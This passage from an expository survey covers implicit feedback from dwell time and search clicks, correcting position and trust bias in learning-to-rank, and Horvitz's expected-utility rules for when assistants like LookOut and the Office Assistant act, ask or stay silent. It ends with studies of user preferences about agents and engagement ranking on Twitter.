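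White and Kelly set the thresholds from the median display times in a sample of 412 pages. The single threshold for everyone was 11 seconds. The thresholds for individual students ran from 4 to 49 seconds, and those for task groups ran from 4 seconds for jobs and funding to 29 seconds for teaching. The thresholds for combinations varied even more, as these examples from five of the students show:

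| Student | News and weather | Shopping and selling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 43 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 7 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 6 | 9 seconds | 1 second |
| 7 | 74 seconds | 35 seconds |

Most of these students stayed longer on news than on shopping, but student 4 did the opposite. A 20-second visit to a news page would pass the threshold for students 4 and 6 and fail it for the other three.

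White and Kelly tested the thresholds on the remaining 2,329 pages by simulating a search assistant. It started with a three-word query taken from the student's task labels. Whenever a student had kept a page open for at least the threshold time, the assistant assumed that the page was relevant. It picked six words that were typical of the pages it had accepted so far, added them to the query, and searched again. The researchers then checked how many of the top ten results the student had rated as useful. The table gives the change in that number compared with using 11 seconds for everyone:

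| Threshold set for | After 10 accepted pages | After 20 accepted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | +35% | +44% |
| Each person | −15% | −20% |
| Each combination of person and task | +3% | −2% |

Adjusting the threshold to the task improved the results, but adjusting it to the person made them worse. These effects were not statistically significant until the assistant had accepted ten pages. By 20 pages, each method had data from at most 14 combinations of student and task.

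White and Kelly had not expected personal thresholds to do harm. They suggested that different people doing the same task may behave more consistently than one person doing different tasks. Their data give this only limited support, because the students' thresholds for academic research alone ranged from 3 to 34 seconds.

Too little data probably explains part of the result. Thresholds for each combination can represent everything that thresholds for each task can, so with unlimited data they should do at least as well. But the 412 sample pages had to cover up to 46 combinations, an average of about nine pages each, and some combinations had none. A lack of data explains the result for personal thresholds less well, because the seven students had about 59 sample pages each on average, compared with about 46 for each of the nine task groups. The pages were spread unevenly across students,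 though, and one student supplied only 72 of the 2,741 pages in the whole collection. The study is therefore better evidence that the task matters than that personalization is harmful.

The students in this test labeled their own tasks, so the assistant did not have to infer what they were doing. White and Kelly proposed that a search system could offer a short list of task groups and let people pick the one they were working on. They cited earlier research in which people were willing to divide their computer work by task when the software made it easy. Choosing a task once takes less effort than rating every page, but the system still has to ask people what they are doing, as WebWatcher did with its search form.

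## Clicks on search results

Clicking a search result is more deliberate than leaving a page on the screen, because the person has picked it from a list of titles and short extracts. Search engines can also collect huge numbers of clicks at almost no cost. By the early 2000s, several research groups were using clicks to improve rankings, often by treating each one as an endorsement of the page.

Thorsten Joachims, who had worked on WebWatcher, tested this assumption with a group at Cornell University by tracking people's eyes as they searched. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports the first results. A longer 2007 article, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, analyzes the same experiments further.

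### Searching Google under an eye tracker

The participants were students, and each answered the same ten questions, starting from Google. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician. The other five asked for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. Participants wrote their own queries and searched as they normally would. They knew the study was about how people search the web, but not that the researchers were interested in the results page.

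In the first phase, 34 people saw Google's results in their usual order, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. The second phase had 22 participants, with usable data for 16. A server between the browser and Google changed the order of the results for some of them:

- Six people saw the normal order.
- Five saw the top two results swapped.
- Five saw the whole page of results, usually ten, in reverse.

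When the researchers asked afterwards, nobody had suspected any manipulation.

The researchers also collected explicit judgements of every result. Five judges, who had not taken part in the searches, ranked the results by how promising their descriptions looked for answering the question. They could rank results as equal, and they saw them in random order so Google's ranking could not influence them. For the second phase, judges also ranked the pages themselves.

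These judgements are explicit, but they came from people other than the searchers. That matters little here, because the researchers had set the questions and the judges knew what each searcher was looking for. In everyday searches, a judge would often have to guess what someone meant by a query.

### Why people click on worse results

People did respond to relevance. When the results were reversed, the average click moved down the page from position 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

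But position also mattered. People looked at the first two results almost equally often, yet clicked on the first far more. The first result might simply have been better, so the researchers checked what happened when the judges preferred the second:

| Order shown | Better result, according to the judges | Searches with a click on the first only | Searches with a click on the second only |
|---|---|---|---|
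| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The better result won 34 of 36 times when it came first and 9 of 24 times when it came second. The difference was statistically significant in both conditions. If only relevance mattered, the better result would have won equally often in either position.

Joachims and colleagues called this *trust bias*, meaning that people click on high results because they trust the search engine to put the best ones first. But the data also fit a simpler explanation, that some people may have taken the first acceptable result without comparing it with any other. In the first phase, people who clicked on the first result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57 percent of the time. By 2007, Joachims and colleagues were presenting trust as a conjecture about why position had this effect.

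They also found that clicks depended on the quality of the other results. Judges had ranked the results by relevance, with 1 as the best. The average rank of the clicked results was 2.10 in the normal condition and 2.45 in the reversed one, so people clicked on less relevant results when the list was worse. However, the reversed lists put the weakest results at the top, so position could also explain part of this difference.

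A click does not show that a page is relevant. The person may have clicked on a mediocre result because it came first or because the others looked worse.

### Reading a click as a comparison

Suppose a search returns five results, A to E, and the person clicks on A and C. If each click is an endorsement, then A and C are relevant and the other three are not. Joachims and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule, which they called "Click > Skip Above". It assumes only that the person prefers a clicked result to any unclicked result above it. Applied to this search, the rule works as follows:

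- A has nothing above it, so the click on A produces no comparison.
- C has A and B above it. The person clicked on A but skipped B, so the rule infers that they prefer C to B.
- D and E are below the last click. The person may never have seen them, so the rule infers nothing about them.

The whole search produces one comparison. In the first phase of the study, the average was 1.37 per query.

An ordinary search engine has no eye tracker, so the rule depends on the assumption that people looked at the results they skipped. The eye-tracking data mostly support this. People who clicked on the third result had already looked at the second one 83 percent of the time. They looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time, which is a good reason to infer nothing about D.

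The rule also reduces both distortions. Someone who trusts the ranking and clicks on the top result produces no comparison. Because the rule infers only that C is better than B, it can be right even if the whole list is poor.

The researchers checked these comparisons against the judges' orderings, leaving out ties. Random guesses would have agreed half the time.

| What the judges compared | Agreement between clicks and judges | Agreement between judges |
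|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, first phase | 80.8% | 89.5% |
| Descriptions, second phase | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| Pages, second phase | 78.2% | 86.4% |

The judges' agreement with each other is a rough upper limit on how well clicks could be expected to match their judgments, and the clicks came fairly close to it. Clicks matched judgments of whole pages slightly less well, probably because people had read only the description when they clicked. Changing the order of the results made no significant difference to the rule's accuracy, but each condition had only five or six people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

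In the first phase, comparisons based on a person's last click on a page were right 83 percent of the time, while those based only on earlier clicks were right 67 percent. Someone who comes back and clicks on another result may not have found what they wanted the first time.

Queries that received no clicks, about 40 percent of those in the second phase, were informative too. Suppose someone searches for "oed", clicks on nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks on a result. One could infer that they prefer that result to the top result of the first search. Such inferences agreed with the judges' ordering of the pages 85 percent of the time. However, the researchers knew which queries belonged to the same question, and a search engine would have to work that out.

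The main weakness of "Click > Skip Above" is that its comparisons always contradict the order on the screen. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that programs trained on such comparisons tend to reverse the existing ranking. Suppose result A is better than result B, and 100 people see them in that order. If 90 people click only on A and the other 10 click only on B by mistake, the 90 produce no comparisons and the 10 produce 10 wrong ones. A program trained on these would move B above A.

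### Weighting clicks by the chance that someone looked

The 2016 paper proposed a correction that uses every click. In its simplest form, it assumes that people click on a result if they look at it and find it relevant:

chance of a click = chance of looking at that position × chance that the result is relevant

To remove the effect of position, the program gives more weight to clicks in places where people seldom look:

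weight of a click = 1 ÷ chance of looking at that position

In one simulation, people looked at the tenth result 10 percent of the time, so a click there counted as ten clicks. Suppose 100 people see a list and all of them look at the first result. If 30 click on the first result and 5 click on the tenth, the weighted totals are 30 and 50, so the tenth result seems more relevant.

The researchers estimated how often people look at each position by running an experiment on a working search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with one from a randomly chosen position. The same result appeared in different places, so changes in its click rate reflected its position rather than its quality.

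They then trained one ranking with the weights and one without, and compared them by mixing results from both in one list. The weighted ranking won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This test also relied on clicks, so it shows that people chose the weighted ranking's results more often but doesn't measure whether those results served them better.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) proved in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* that weighting cannot remove trust bias. Weighting makes up for clicks that are missing because people did not look, whereas trust adds clicks on irrelevant results. Their method therefore subtracts the expected number of mistaken clicks before rescaling the rest. Suppose 30 of 100 people would click on the top result if it were irrelevant to all of them, and 90 would if it were relevant to all of them. If 54 click, the estimated chance that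 the result is relevant is (54 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 40 percent.

### How well the correction works on real searches

Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on simulated clicks, which follow rules the researchers chose. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used real logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Experts had also rated the relevance of results for about 7,000 queries on a scale from 0 to 4.

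Correcting for position reliably improved predictions of what people would click on, but it did not consistently improve agreement with experts' ratings. In one comparison, Hager and colleagues trained language models on clicks and scored each model's ranking by how near the top it placed the results that experts had rated highly. A random order scored about 6.7. A model trained on clicks weighted to correct for position scored 7.5, and a similar model trained without any correction scored 8.5.

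So a system can become better at predicting clicks without becoming better at finding what experts consider relevant. It is less clear whether clicks or expert ratings are closer to what the searchers wanted, since experts may value different pages than the people who typed the queries. The test also put the click-trained models at a disadvantage, because people had clicked only on top-ten results, while the experts had also rated results from much further down.

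Clicks may contain information that a reader of the text would miss. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings trained on clicks with rankings trained on a language model's relevance labels. The click-trained rankings did better on common queries and seemed to make better use of signs of a page's quality and authority. The label-trained rankings did better on less common queries, for which there are few clicks. There are many such queries. In the first phase of the Cornell study, 70 percent of queries occurred only once, even though everyone was answering the same ten questions.

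More clicks do not always help, however. Suppose result A always appears first and gets clicks from 40 percent of people, while result B always appears second and gets clicks from 20 percent. The results might be equally relevant, with people looking at the second position half as often. Or people might look at both positions equally often, with A twice as relevant. Any number of further clicks in the same proportions would fit both explanations.

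In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) analyzed this problem for a type of model popular in industry. They showed that such a model can separate relevance from position only if the same results, or similar ones, appear in different positions. Even then, the existing ranking can amplify the model's errors if the model's assumptions about people's behavior are wrong.

The usual methods also don't show when the data fit several explanations. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, point out that these methods produce a single estimate of relevance with no measure of confidence. Their method estimates how plausible each possible relevance value is. An agent that acts alone only above a confidence threshold, as the MIT agents did, would need a measure like this.

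### Learning from one's own display

If A and B are equally relevant, a program that ranks results by clicks will keep A first, and A will keep getting twice as many clicks. The program's original choice, which may have been arbitrary, then looks better supported every day. In the 2016 simulations, a program that did not account for position barely improved as it received more clicks.

The same thing can happen in any system that learns from how people respond to what it shows them, including CAP with its default meeting times. To measure how much its display affects people's choices, the system has to vary what it shows, as the researchers did when they swapped results. The drawback is that some people see a worse result first.

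Improving the ranking can make the problem worse. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a person who knows that the order of results is informative but imperfect, and who must spend some effort to look at each result. The person stops when the best result so far is good enough compared with what they expect from the rest, so trusting the top result can be sensible. But as the ranking improves, more people stop at the first result, and the search engine gets less information about the lower ones, including any that should move up.

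Ma suggests learning from how far down the list people look instead of from what they click on. On Baidu's logs, rankings trained this way agreed with experts more closely than comparable click-trained rankings did. But how far people look is also ambiguous. Someone who stops after the first result may have found what they wanted, or may have decided the rest of the list was not worth reading. A purchase or completed booking would help distinguish the two, but a search for who discovered an antibiotic leads to neither.

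## LookOut and the Office Assistant: when to act, ask or stay silent

Unlike a search engine, which has to show something for every query, an assistant can leave the person alone, so it needs to judge whether its help is worth the interruption. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a rule for this and built it into a program called LookOut.

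LookOut worked with Microsoft Outlook's mail and calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut checked whether the sender seemed to be proposing a meeting. If a colleague had written yesterday to suggest lunch "tomorrow", LookOut could work out that this meant today, open the calendar at the right place and fill in a draft appointment for the user to correct or save. If it could not identify a day and time, it displayed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

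Before doing any of this, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar after reading the message. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

### The threshold for acting

Leaving questions aside for the moment, there are four possible outcomes, because LookOut either acts or does nothing, and the user either wants the help or doesn't. Horvitz gave each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants help, then

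value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

LookOut should act when the first value is higher. To find where that begins, set the two equal and collect the terms:

p × [u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted)] = (1 − p) × [u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)]

The first bracket is the benefit of giving help that the user wants, or B. The second is the cost of giving help that the user doesn't want, or C. Solving for p gives the threshold, which Horvitz wrote as p*:

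p* = C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Then B is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and C is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 40 percent. If LookOut estimates a 50 percent chance that the user wants help, acting is worth 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 0.7, so it should act.

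Now suppose the user is concentrating on something else and would find an unwanted calendar window much more annoying. The utility of unwanted action falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so C rises to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60 percent. At a 50 percent chance, acting is now worth only 0.55, so LookOut should leave the user alone, even though its estimate of what the user wants hasn't changed.

Other circumstances lower the threshold. Horvitz mentions that a large screen makes an unnecessary window less annoying, and that a user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't appear. If the utility of doing nothing for someone who wants help falls from 0.4 to 0.1 in the original table, the threshold drops from 40 percent to about 31 percent.

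The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. If unwanted help harms the user four times as much as wanted help benefits them, the threshold is 80 percent. LookOut came with default utilities that users could change, and it also let them set the thresholds directly, as the MIT agents did. A user who sets a threshold is implicitly choosing that ratio, perhaps without realizing it.

### When asking is better

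A question usually costs less than an unwanted action but is also less useful than a correct one, because the user has to answer it. Suppose that asking has a utility of 0.8 if the user wants help and 0.9 if they don't. With the utilities in the table, the same method gives two thresholds:

- Asking becomes better than doing nothing at 20 percent, because 0.4 × p = 0.1 × (1 − p) at that point.
- Acting becomes better than asking at 60 percent, because 0.2 × p = 0.3 × (1 − p) at that point.

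LookOut should therefore stay silent below 20 percent, ask between 20 and 60 percent, and act above 60 percent. At 40 percent, acting and doing nothing each have an expected utility of 0.76, while asking has an expected utility of 0.86.

If the utility of unwanted action falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the upper threshold rises from 60 to 80 percent, so LookOut asks more often. But a user who is concentrating will probably mind questions more too. If the utility of an unwanted question falls to 0.6, LookOut should stay silent up to 50 percent, act above about 71 percent, and ask only in the narrower range between. If that utility is 0.4 or less, asking is not the best choice at any probability.

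LookOut was designed to make its questions easy to answer or ignore. It could ask them aloud through an animated character and accept spoken answers such as "sure" or "go away". If the user did not respond, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer before doing so when LookOut estimated a higher chance that the user wanted help.

Timing also affects how disruptive an offer is. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. They waited longer on longer messages, though not in direct proportion. LookOut used this relationship to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and it could adjust the delay to an individual user.

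### What the estimate leaves out

The rule depends on an accurate probability. Half of LookOut's training messages were relevant to the calendar, but the share in most people's mail is probably much lower. Suppose it is one in ten, and LookOut, assuming an even split, estimates a 65 percent chance that a message calls for scheduling. The evidence in the message favors scheduling by 65 to 35, but the probability is only about 17 percent if the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. With the original utilities, LookOut would create an appointment when it should have stayed silent. Horvitz does not mention a correction for this, though LookOut went on learning from each user's own mail, which would reduce the error over time.

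LookOut learned by checking whether the user opened the calendar or scheduled something soon after reading a message. This is a reasonable sign that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, but not that they wanted LookOut to do it. If someone likes to arrange every meeting by hand, LookOut would wrongly count their scheduling as many examples of wanted help. The formula can account for this preference if the user lowers the utility of action, but LookOut would not learn it from their scheduling.

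Horvitz clearly explains how to choose between acting and asking, but gives little evidence of how well the choices worked in practice. He reports no figures for how often LookOut's guesses were right and no trial of whether people were better off with it.

### Lumière and the experts behind the screen

Horvitz and others at Microsoft had begun working on a related problem in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that monitored people using Excel and inferred what they needed help with.

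They first tested whether human experts could do this. People with different levels of skill worked on spreadsheet tasks, believing an experimental help system was tracking them. In fact, experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed the advice. Nobody had told the experts what the tasks were.

The experts could identify people's goals, but they found it hard and were usually uncertain. Sometimes they understood what a person was doing only after some confusion. People had heard that the system was experimental, but they still read its advice carefully and often took it seriously. When the advice was wrong, many began trying out the features it described. The experts took this to mean they had guessed the goal correctly and gave more advice of the same kind, which led people further from their task.

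The MIT agents could have been misled in the same way, because they also learned from accepted suggestions. The experts did improve with practice, offering advice less readily, breaking it into small steps, and beginning it with conditions such as "if you are trying to do x".

The studies also showed which behavior suggested that someone needed help, including searching through several menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing an action, and closing a dialog box without using it. The researchers combined such signs in a *Bayesian network*, a model of how likely each observation is under different circumstances.

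Suppose users would welcome help 10 percent of the time, and they pause in 60 percent of those moments and 20 percent of others. A pause then raises the chance that a user would welcome help from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose also that users have just searched through several menus in 50 percent of the moments when they would welcome help and 10 percent of others. If the two signs are otherwise independent, seeing both raises the chance to 62.5 percent. Neither sign is conclusive. A person may pause because the phone rang, and Lumière's network included distraction as another cause of pausing.

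The prototype also reduced the weight of older actions as the user moved on. It offered help without a request only when the estimated chance that the user wanted it passed a threshold the user had set. Each offer came with a slider for moving the threshold toward "bother me less" or "bother me more". *Lumiere Project* compares this slider to a volume control. The offer appeared in a small window that did not interrupt typing and closed with a brief apology if the user ignored it.

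### What reached Office 97

Microsoft released the Office Assistant with Office 97 in January 1997. Its default character was a cartoon paper clip called Clippit, better known as Clippy. According to Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), the Office team built the assistant on code from Microsoft Bob, an unsuccessful product with animated helpers, and drew some of its motivation from Horvitz's prototype.

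The Assistant used only part of the research:

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | about 40 problems | up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Evidence from actions | combinations of actions over time | a few simple, recent actions |
| User's question and recent actions | combined | analyzed separately |
| Record of the user's skills | kept between sessions | none |
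| Help without a request | when the estimated chance passed the user's threshold | tips triggered by fairly simple rules |

The Bayesian part of the Assistant ran only when the user asked for help. Horvitz writes that the research team worried that the rule-based tips would distract people, and hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian method to decide when to offer help. Salon (1997) reported that Horvitz was already playing down how intelligent the Assistant was.

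The part of the Office Assistant that responded only when users asked a question seems to have impressed at least some people. Microsoft's *More about learning from the past* describes a user who asked how to send Christmas cards to all her contacts and was amazed when the Assistant directed her to the mail merge feature.

The unrequested tips caused more trouble. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, describes the best-known one in the Clippy chapter of Hardcore Software. If a user opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant displayed a message saying that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. Accepting opened a complicated series of options, most of which people did not use. Sinofsky considers this prompt the team's crucial mistake.

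The guess behind the prompt was probably right most of the time, since people who type "Dear" and a name are usually writing a letter. But someone writing a letter doesn't necessarily want help with it. Suppose 95 percent of the people who saw the prompt were writing a letter and 5 percent wanted help. With the utilities used for LookOut, interrupting them is worth 0.62 on average and doing nothing is worth 0.97. A program that used the 5 percent chance that a person wanted help would therefore stay silent, while one that used the 95 percent chance that the person was writing a letter would interrupt every time.

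Later accounts of the Assistant's reception are mostly hostile. Fortune (2016) calls it "almost universally reviled". In Hardcore Software, Sinofsky recalls a more mixed response. People who tried it during development praised it more often than most would now believe, while technical users often wanted to turn it off at once. Lisa Gurry of Microsoft told WNYC Studios that it had been quite popular at first, though she was promoting its replacement. None of these accounts gives survey figures, but Microsoft's decision to stop enabling the Assistant by default suggests lasting dissatisfaction. The change took effect on April 11, 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026).

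People also disagree about whether using more of Lumière would have saved the Office Assistant. Sinofsky writes that the Bayesian method was inadequate for a product with so many commands, and he resented a researcher's later remark that Microsoft had used too little of it. Horvitz's concern about the tips was well founded, and offering help only when the estimated probability that the user wanted it was high enough might well have stopped the letter prompt. Sinofsky's doubt is also reasonable, because human experts had struggled to infer people's goals in one program, and the Assistant had to cover thousands of goals in several. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs with ordinary users. The Assistant's failure is even harder to interpret because some people may have disliked the animated paper clip more than its timing.

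### Preferences about being helped

A calendar agent may infer that a user prefers mornings but not whether the user wants it to mention this, suggest another time or move the meeting. Schiaffino and Amandi (2004), in *User–Interface Agent Interaction*, surveyed 42 people aged 21 to 50 about what they wanted agents to do in such situations. About five were experts who had developed interface agents, and 27 had used some, including a calendar agent from Schiaffino and Amandi's group in Argentina. The other ten had used only the assistants in Microsoft Office.

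The survey asked when an agent should be allowed to act on the person's behalf:

| Condition | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Only if they are sure what the agent will do | 45% |
| Only if they ask it to | 36% |
| Only in certain situations | 15% |
| Never | 4% |
| Always | 0% |

Most participants also set conditions on being interrupted. Three quarters would accept an interruption about something important and relevant to them, 14 percent would accept none, and 10 percent did not mind interruptions at all.

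Seven of the ten least experienced people wanted an agent to stay in the background until they called it, compared with 30 percent of those with intermediate experience. Schiaffino and Amandi attribute this to inexperienced users' fear of autonomous assistants. But these people knew agents only from Microsoft Office, so they may have been reacting to the Office agent rather than to autonomous assistants in general.

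The answers about mistakes fit the idea that different actions need different thresholds. Eighty-five percent of people said they would be angrier about a wrong action or a severe mistake than about, for example, getting a suggestion when they wanted a warning. Ninety percent said they would tolerate errors at first but not after using an agent for a long time. Maes and Kozierok had expected users to delegate more as an agent improved, but these answers suggest that users' standards also rise over that time, so an agent whose accuracy stays the same may become less acceptable.

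Well over half of those asked also said they would not mind giving feedback at first but would find it annoying later. An agent that asked less often over time to avoid annoying them would have fewer explicit responses to help it notice changes in their preferences.

The participants were stating wishes, partly about agents they had never used, and they might behave differently with a real one. Many also could not say in advance what they wanted. When asked, 40 percent could not name a situation in which they clearly preferred one kind of help to another.

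### Learning when to warn and when to suggest

Schiaffino and Amandi therefore wrote programs to learn these preferences from people's reactions. Their paper *Polite Personal Agents* (2006) gives the example of John Smith, who is scheduling a meeting for late Friday afternoon. One participant, Dean, never schedules meetings at that time, so the agent warns Smith, who then asks it for another date. The agent records that it gave a warning when Smith wanted a suggestion.

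From many such records, the program looks for *association rules*, which are patterns of the form "in this situation, this kind of help usually gets this reaction". It then calculates how certain it is about each preference:

certainty = 0.7 × support + 0.15 × share of evidence in favor − 0.15 × share of evidence against

Support is the share of all recorded interactions in which the situation and the reaction occur together. In one example, 60 percent of the recorded interactions include Smith asking the agent to interrupt him next time, and all the other evidence is consistent with this. The certainty is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.57, well above the 0.2 the program requires, so the agent will interrupt him the next time this situation arises.

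Because support is measured across all interactions, the program learns little about rare situations. In the same example, it ignores any pattern that appears in less than 10 percent of the records. If Smith always wants a warning before a clash with a medical appointment, but such clashes make up 3 percent of the records, the agent ignores that pattern and relies instead on its confidence in the suggestion it could make.

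An agent that uses only confidence thresholds, like the MIT agents, would make a different kind of mistake. If it were 95 percent sure which alternative date Smith would choose, it would suggest or book that date, even if Smith wanted only a warning and preferred to deal with the problem himself. Its confidence would be about the date, but Smith objected to the agent handling the problem for him.

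To compare the two methods, Schiaffino and Amandi interviewed 12 of the 42 people about the help they wanted and built 39 sets of interactions from their answers. These covered new events, overlapping events, events on holidays, and events too close together to allow for travel. The agent with the learned profile chose the right kind of help 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 60 percent for the agent with confidence thresholds. The profile helped most when a problem was frequent and the person wanted only a warning. When the person wanted only a warning about an infrequent problem, the two methods performed about equally.

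A choice counted as right in this test if it matched what the person had said they wanted in the interview. But the researchers had also built the interactions from those interviews, so nobody in the data reacted differently from how they said they would. Much like the MIT calendar test, this one shows that the program could recover preferences that people applied consistently.

Two other studies tested people as they used a calendar agent. *Using Association Rules to Learn Users’ Assistance Requirements* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2004) tested 20 people, and *Personalizing user–agent interaction* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2005) tested 30. In each study, half the people had an agent that learned how they wanted to be helped, and half had one that did not. According to users' feedback, the learning agents chose the right kind of help more often and improved over 14 sessions, but they were right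 no more than about 70 percent of the time in either study. The results appear only as graphs of averages, without a statistical test, and with 10 or 15 people in each group, differences between the people could explain some of the gap. Still, the results point in the same direction as the larger comparison.

The MIT design let users set different thresholds for different actions, so Schiaffino and Amandi overstated their criticism that confidence-based agents use the same fixed thresholds for every action and situation. Their objection to LookOut is stronger because its utilities, though they could vary with the situation, came from designers or users, and 40 percent of the people in the survey could not say when they wanted which kind of help. Learning from users' reactions is one way to estimate those utilities.

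### Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at two conferences whether interfaces should rely on agents at all. *Interactions* magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman had coined the term *direct manipulation* for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the results immediately and can easily undo them. Maes argued that people would increasingly have to delegate work to agents.

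Shneiderman showed a display that plotted the ages of about 4,700 young offenders against the number of days until a decision on their treatment. Unexpected lines looked like a programming error but turned out to be groups of people arrested together in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display.

Shneiderman's best argument was about responsibility. People who understand an interface and can predict what it will do are willing to take responsibility for the result, but when an agent acts, it may be unclear who is at fault. A colleague of Maes took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and after the debate Shneiderman found that most were out of focus. The colleague had not known that the camera focused on whatever was in the center of the picture. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining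 this, the colleague for using the camera, and the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

Maes replied that even a perfect interface does not make people want to do a task. If a car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want a mechanic to do it. She was willing to give up control over the details if the result was satisfactory and saved her time. She also thought Shneiderman's examples favored his side, because they involved professionals working with well-organized data. Her own agents were for untrained people on the web, which was too large and changed too quickly for anyone to display in full.

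Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents needed good direct-manipulation interfaces alongside them, and that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptation, accepting that a program could adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, as long as users could still predict what the program would do.

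Schiaffino and Amandi's survey supports Shneiderman's emphasis on predictability, since the most common condition for letting an agent act was knowing exactly what it would do. The Lumière experiments also showed that unrequested advice can waste the time of people who are trying to work. However, all but 4 percent of those surveyed would let an agent act for them under some condition, which supports Maes's view that people want to delegate. For many of them, the condition was that they had asked the agent to act, which both Shneiderman and Maes could have accepted.

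Horvitz designed LookOut partly in response to this debate. Users could click an icon to call it up, correct its draft appointments by hand, or turn off automatic help entirely. But the expected-utility rule makes a program harder to predict if its thresholds change with the user's attention. The same message might produce an appointment in the morning, a question at noon and nothing in the afternoon. Each response could be the best one at the time, but the program would seem inconsistent to the user. In manual mode, LookOut could mark its icon when it would otherwise have acted, and the user could point at the icon to see what it would have done. This lets users learn how the program behaves before they allow it to act, though they have to do the scheduling by hand in the meantime.

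## Engagement ranking on Twitter compared with what users said they wanted

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, let users switch off its automatic ranking of posts, much as LookOut let its users switch off automatic help. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 percent of active users surveyed in the United States in 2023 were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent were using a chronological one. A ranked feed orders posts without asking the user, so most of these users had in effect delegated the choice of what to read first, whether or not they had thought about it.

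Twitter ranked tweets by predicted *engagement*, meaning what people do with a tweet. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program in use in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it, watch its video or stay on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by engagement relies on the assumption that all of these actions are signs that users want to see such tweets. Milli and colleagues tested that assumption by asking users about the tweets.

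### Twenty tweets from each user

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while covering the page so that the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two feeds helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the person's choice of whom to follow, since someone who follows only angry commentators will find anger in both.

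Each participant then answered questions about all of these tweets, about 20 in total, in random order. The main question for each tweet was whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter, and they could answer yes, no or indifferent. They also judged the author's emotions and their own. If a tweet was political, they judged how partisan and hostile it was and how it made them feel about each political side.

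The table gives each difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. All the differences were statistically significant.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
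| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political opponent | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | | +0.08 |

The differences on the main question are small. If the answers, scored as 1, 0 and −1, have a standard deviation of 0.8, the overall gain of 0.06 standard deviations is about 0.05 points. That is equivalent to 5 in every 100 tweets moving from "indifferent" to "yes". The loss on political tweets is about 0.14 points, equivalent to 14 in every 100 moving from "indifferent" to "no".

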